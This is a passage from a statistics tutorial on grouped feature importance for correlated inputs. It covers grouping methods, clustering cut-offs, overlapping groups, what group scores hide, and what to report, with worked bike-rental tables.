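The new scores describe the new forest. If a hospital uses the original forest, the new scores don't show which columns that forest's predictions depend on. In the bike-rental example, suppose the original model uses only the date. If an analyst keeps season, deletes month and date, and retrains, season scores 5,000 even though the original model doesn't use it.

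The order of the columns in the table also affects which ones are kept, so a kept column's high score isn't evidence that it is better than the deleted ones.

Deleting columns makes sense if the analyst is willing to use the smaller model, which also requires collecting less data. Otherwise, the analyst can keep the original forest and shuffle each cluster from step 4 as a block.

### Choosing the groups

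Analysts can group inputs by meaning or by how strongly they depend on each other. Jullum and colleagues write that there is no gold standard for grouping, and suggest explaining the same prediction with several groupings.

Groups based on meaning are easier to explain, but people can disagree about them. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* groups the same eight inputs to a house-price model in two ways. One grouping puts average occupancy with the number of rooms and the age of the houses, and the other puts it with income and population. Groups based on meaning may also separate inputs that carry the same information, as groups 1 and 2 did in Au and colleagues' simulation.

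Clustering avoids this only if it uses a suitable measure of dependence. Miroshnikov and colleagues built a dataset of seven inputs in three independent groups, with curved relations within the groups. Clustering with a measure based on mutual information recovered the three groups. Clustering with the ordinary correlation coefficient and the same cut-off of 0.7 produced six groups, because the coefficient missed a wave-shaped relation and a circular one.

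The cut-off can be hard to interpret. In the scikit-learn example, a cut-off of 1 doesn't correspond to any particular correlation, because under Ward's method the distance between two tight clusters increases with the number of columns in them.

Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest a way to see how much the cut-off matters. The analyst starts with one input, repeatedly adds the input most correlated with the group, and refits without the group each time. Starting from season, the bike-rental example gives these scores:

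| Group removed | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|
| Season | 0 |
| Season, month | 0 |
| Season, month, date | 2,500 |
| All inputs | 2,900 |

The jump comes when the model loses the last input that can substitute for season. If the cut-off left date out of the group, calendar information would look worthless. A cut-off that put every input in one group would give only the total for the whole model.

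### Inputs that belong to two groups

Temperature belongs with season, because it follows the time of year, and with the weather. Suppose, as in the earlier four-month example, that rentals depend on temperature and that month matters only because it is correlated with temperature. Suppose also that dry days add 40 rentals, independently of the rest. The inputs then explain a variance of 3,900 in total. Refitting without each group gives these scores:

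| Calendar group | Weather group | Calendar score | Weather score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | Temperature, dry day | 0 | 1,300 |
| Month, temperature | Dry day | 3,500 | 400 |
| Month, temperature | Temperature, dry day | 3,500 | 1,300 |

In the first row, the scores leave out the 2,600 that month and temperature can both explain. In the last row, the scores add up to 4,800 because both groups' scores include the 900 that only temperature explains. Each score is correct for its group, but a reader can't treat the scores in the last row as shares of a whole.

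Under the first grouping, shuffling also moves the calendar columns without temperature, which again creates unrealistic rows, such as July days with January temperatures. The second grouping avoids this in the example, but in real data it would break the link between temperature and humidity.

When the Shapley formula treats groups as players, the groups can't overlap, so temperature has to go in one group or form its own. If it forms its own, the formula again has to split the information that month and temperature share.

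### What a group score hides

A group score doesn't show which members the model uses. If an analyst added a column of random numbers to the calendar group and the model didn't use it, the group would still score 5,000.

Jullum and colleagues explain a model's predictions of whether a driver will make a claim in a car-insurance example. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, the "personal information" group, which includes income, education, distance to work and gender, lowers the predicted risk. The driver's track record raises it, as does the car to some extent. A regulator who wants to know whether gender affected the prediction can't tell from the group's score.

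A group can also score lower than one of its members. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models* (Bosschieter, França and colleagues, 2025) studies models that add up a separate function of each input. It scores a group by adding up the members' contributions for each row, then averaging the size of that sum over all rows. For the bike-rental model, this gives the calendar group a score of 50 for any weights. With weights of (2, −1, 0), season alone scores 100, but the group still scores 50 because month cancels half of season's effect.

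Bosschieter and colleagues give a medical example in which old age raises the risk of a disease and medication lowers it. Older patients take more medication, so age and medication could each score highly while the pair scores much lower. The low score correctly reflects the pair's combined effect on actual patients, but it doesn't mean that the medication has little effect.

Gregorutti and colleagues divide a group's score by the number of columns in it, which favours small groups. Au and colleagues tested this with a group of six columns, two of which mattered, and a group of two columns, one of which mattered as much as each of the two in the larger group. The larger group scored about twice as high, but dividing by size ranked the smaller one first. Dividing is useful if each column costs money to collect, but misleading if the reader wants to know how much information the group carries.

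### What to report

A report on feature importance should give readers enough detail to tell which question the scores answer. For the bike-rental example, it could contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dependence found | Season, month and date always agree; dry day is independent of them |
| Grouping | The three calendar columns together, because the date determines the other two |
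| Global method | Joint shuffling on test days, measured by the rise in squared error |
| Local method | SHAP with groups as players and the conditional value function |
| Group scores | Calendar 5,000 and dry day 800; on a dry July day, 50 and 20 |
| Spread over retrained models | Calendar 5,000 in every model; season anywhere from 0 to 5,000 |

An analyst who found the groups by clustering should also report the measure of dependence, the cut-off, and how the scores change when the cut-off is raised or lowered. For SHAP, the analyst should state whether each group's score is a value computed for the group as a single unit, the sum of its members' SHAP values, or the average of their absolute values.

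The spread is useful for both groups and single inputs. In the last row of the table, the calendar group's score is steady but the score for season alone varies, so the models all rely on the time of year but differ in which column they get it from. If a group's score varies a lot, the analyst may have left a substitute out of the group or may have too little data to measure its importance.
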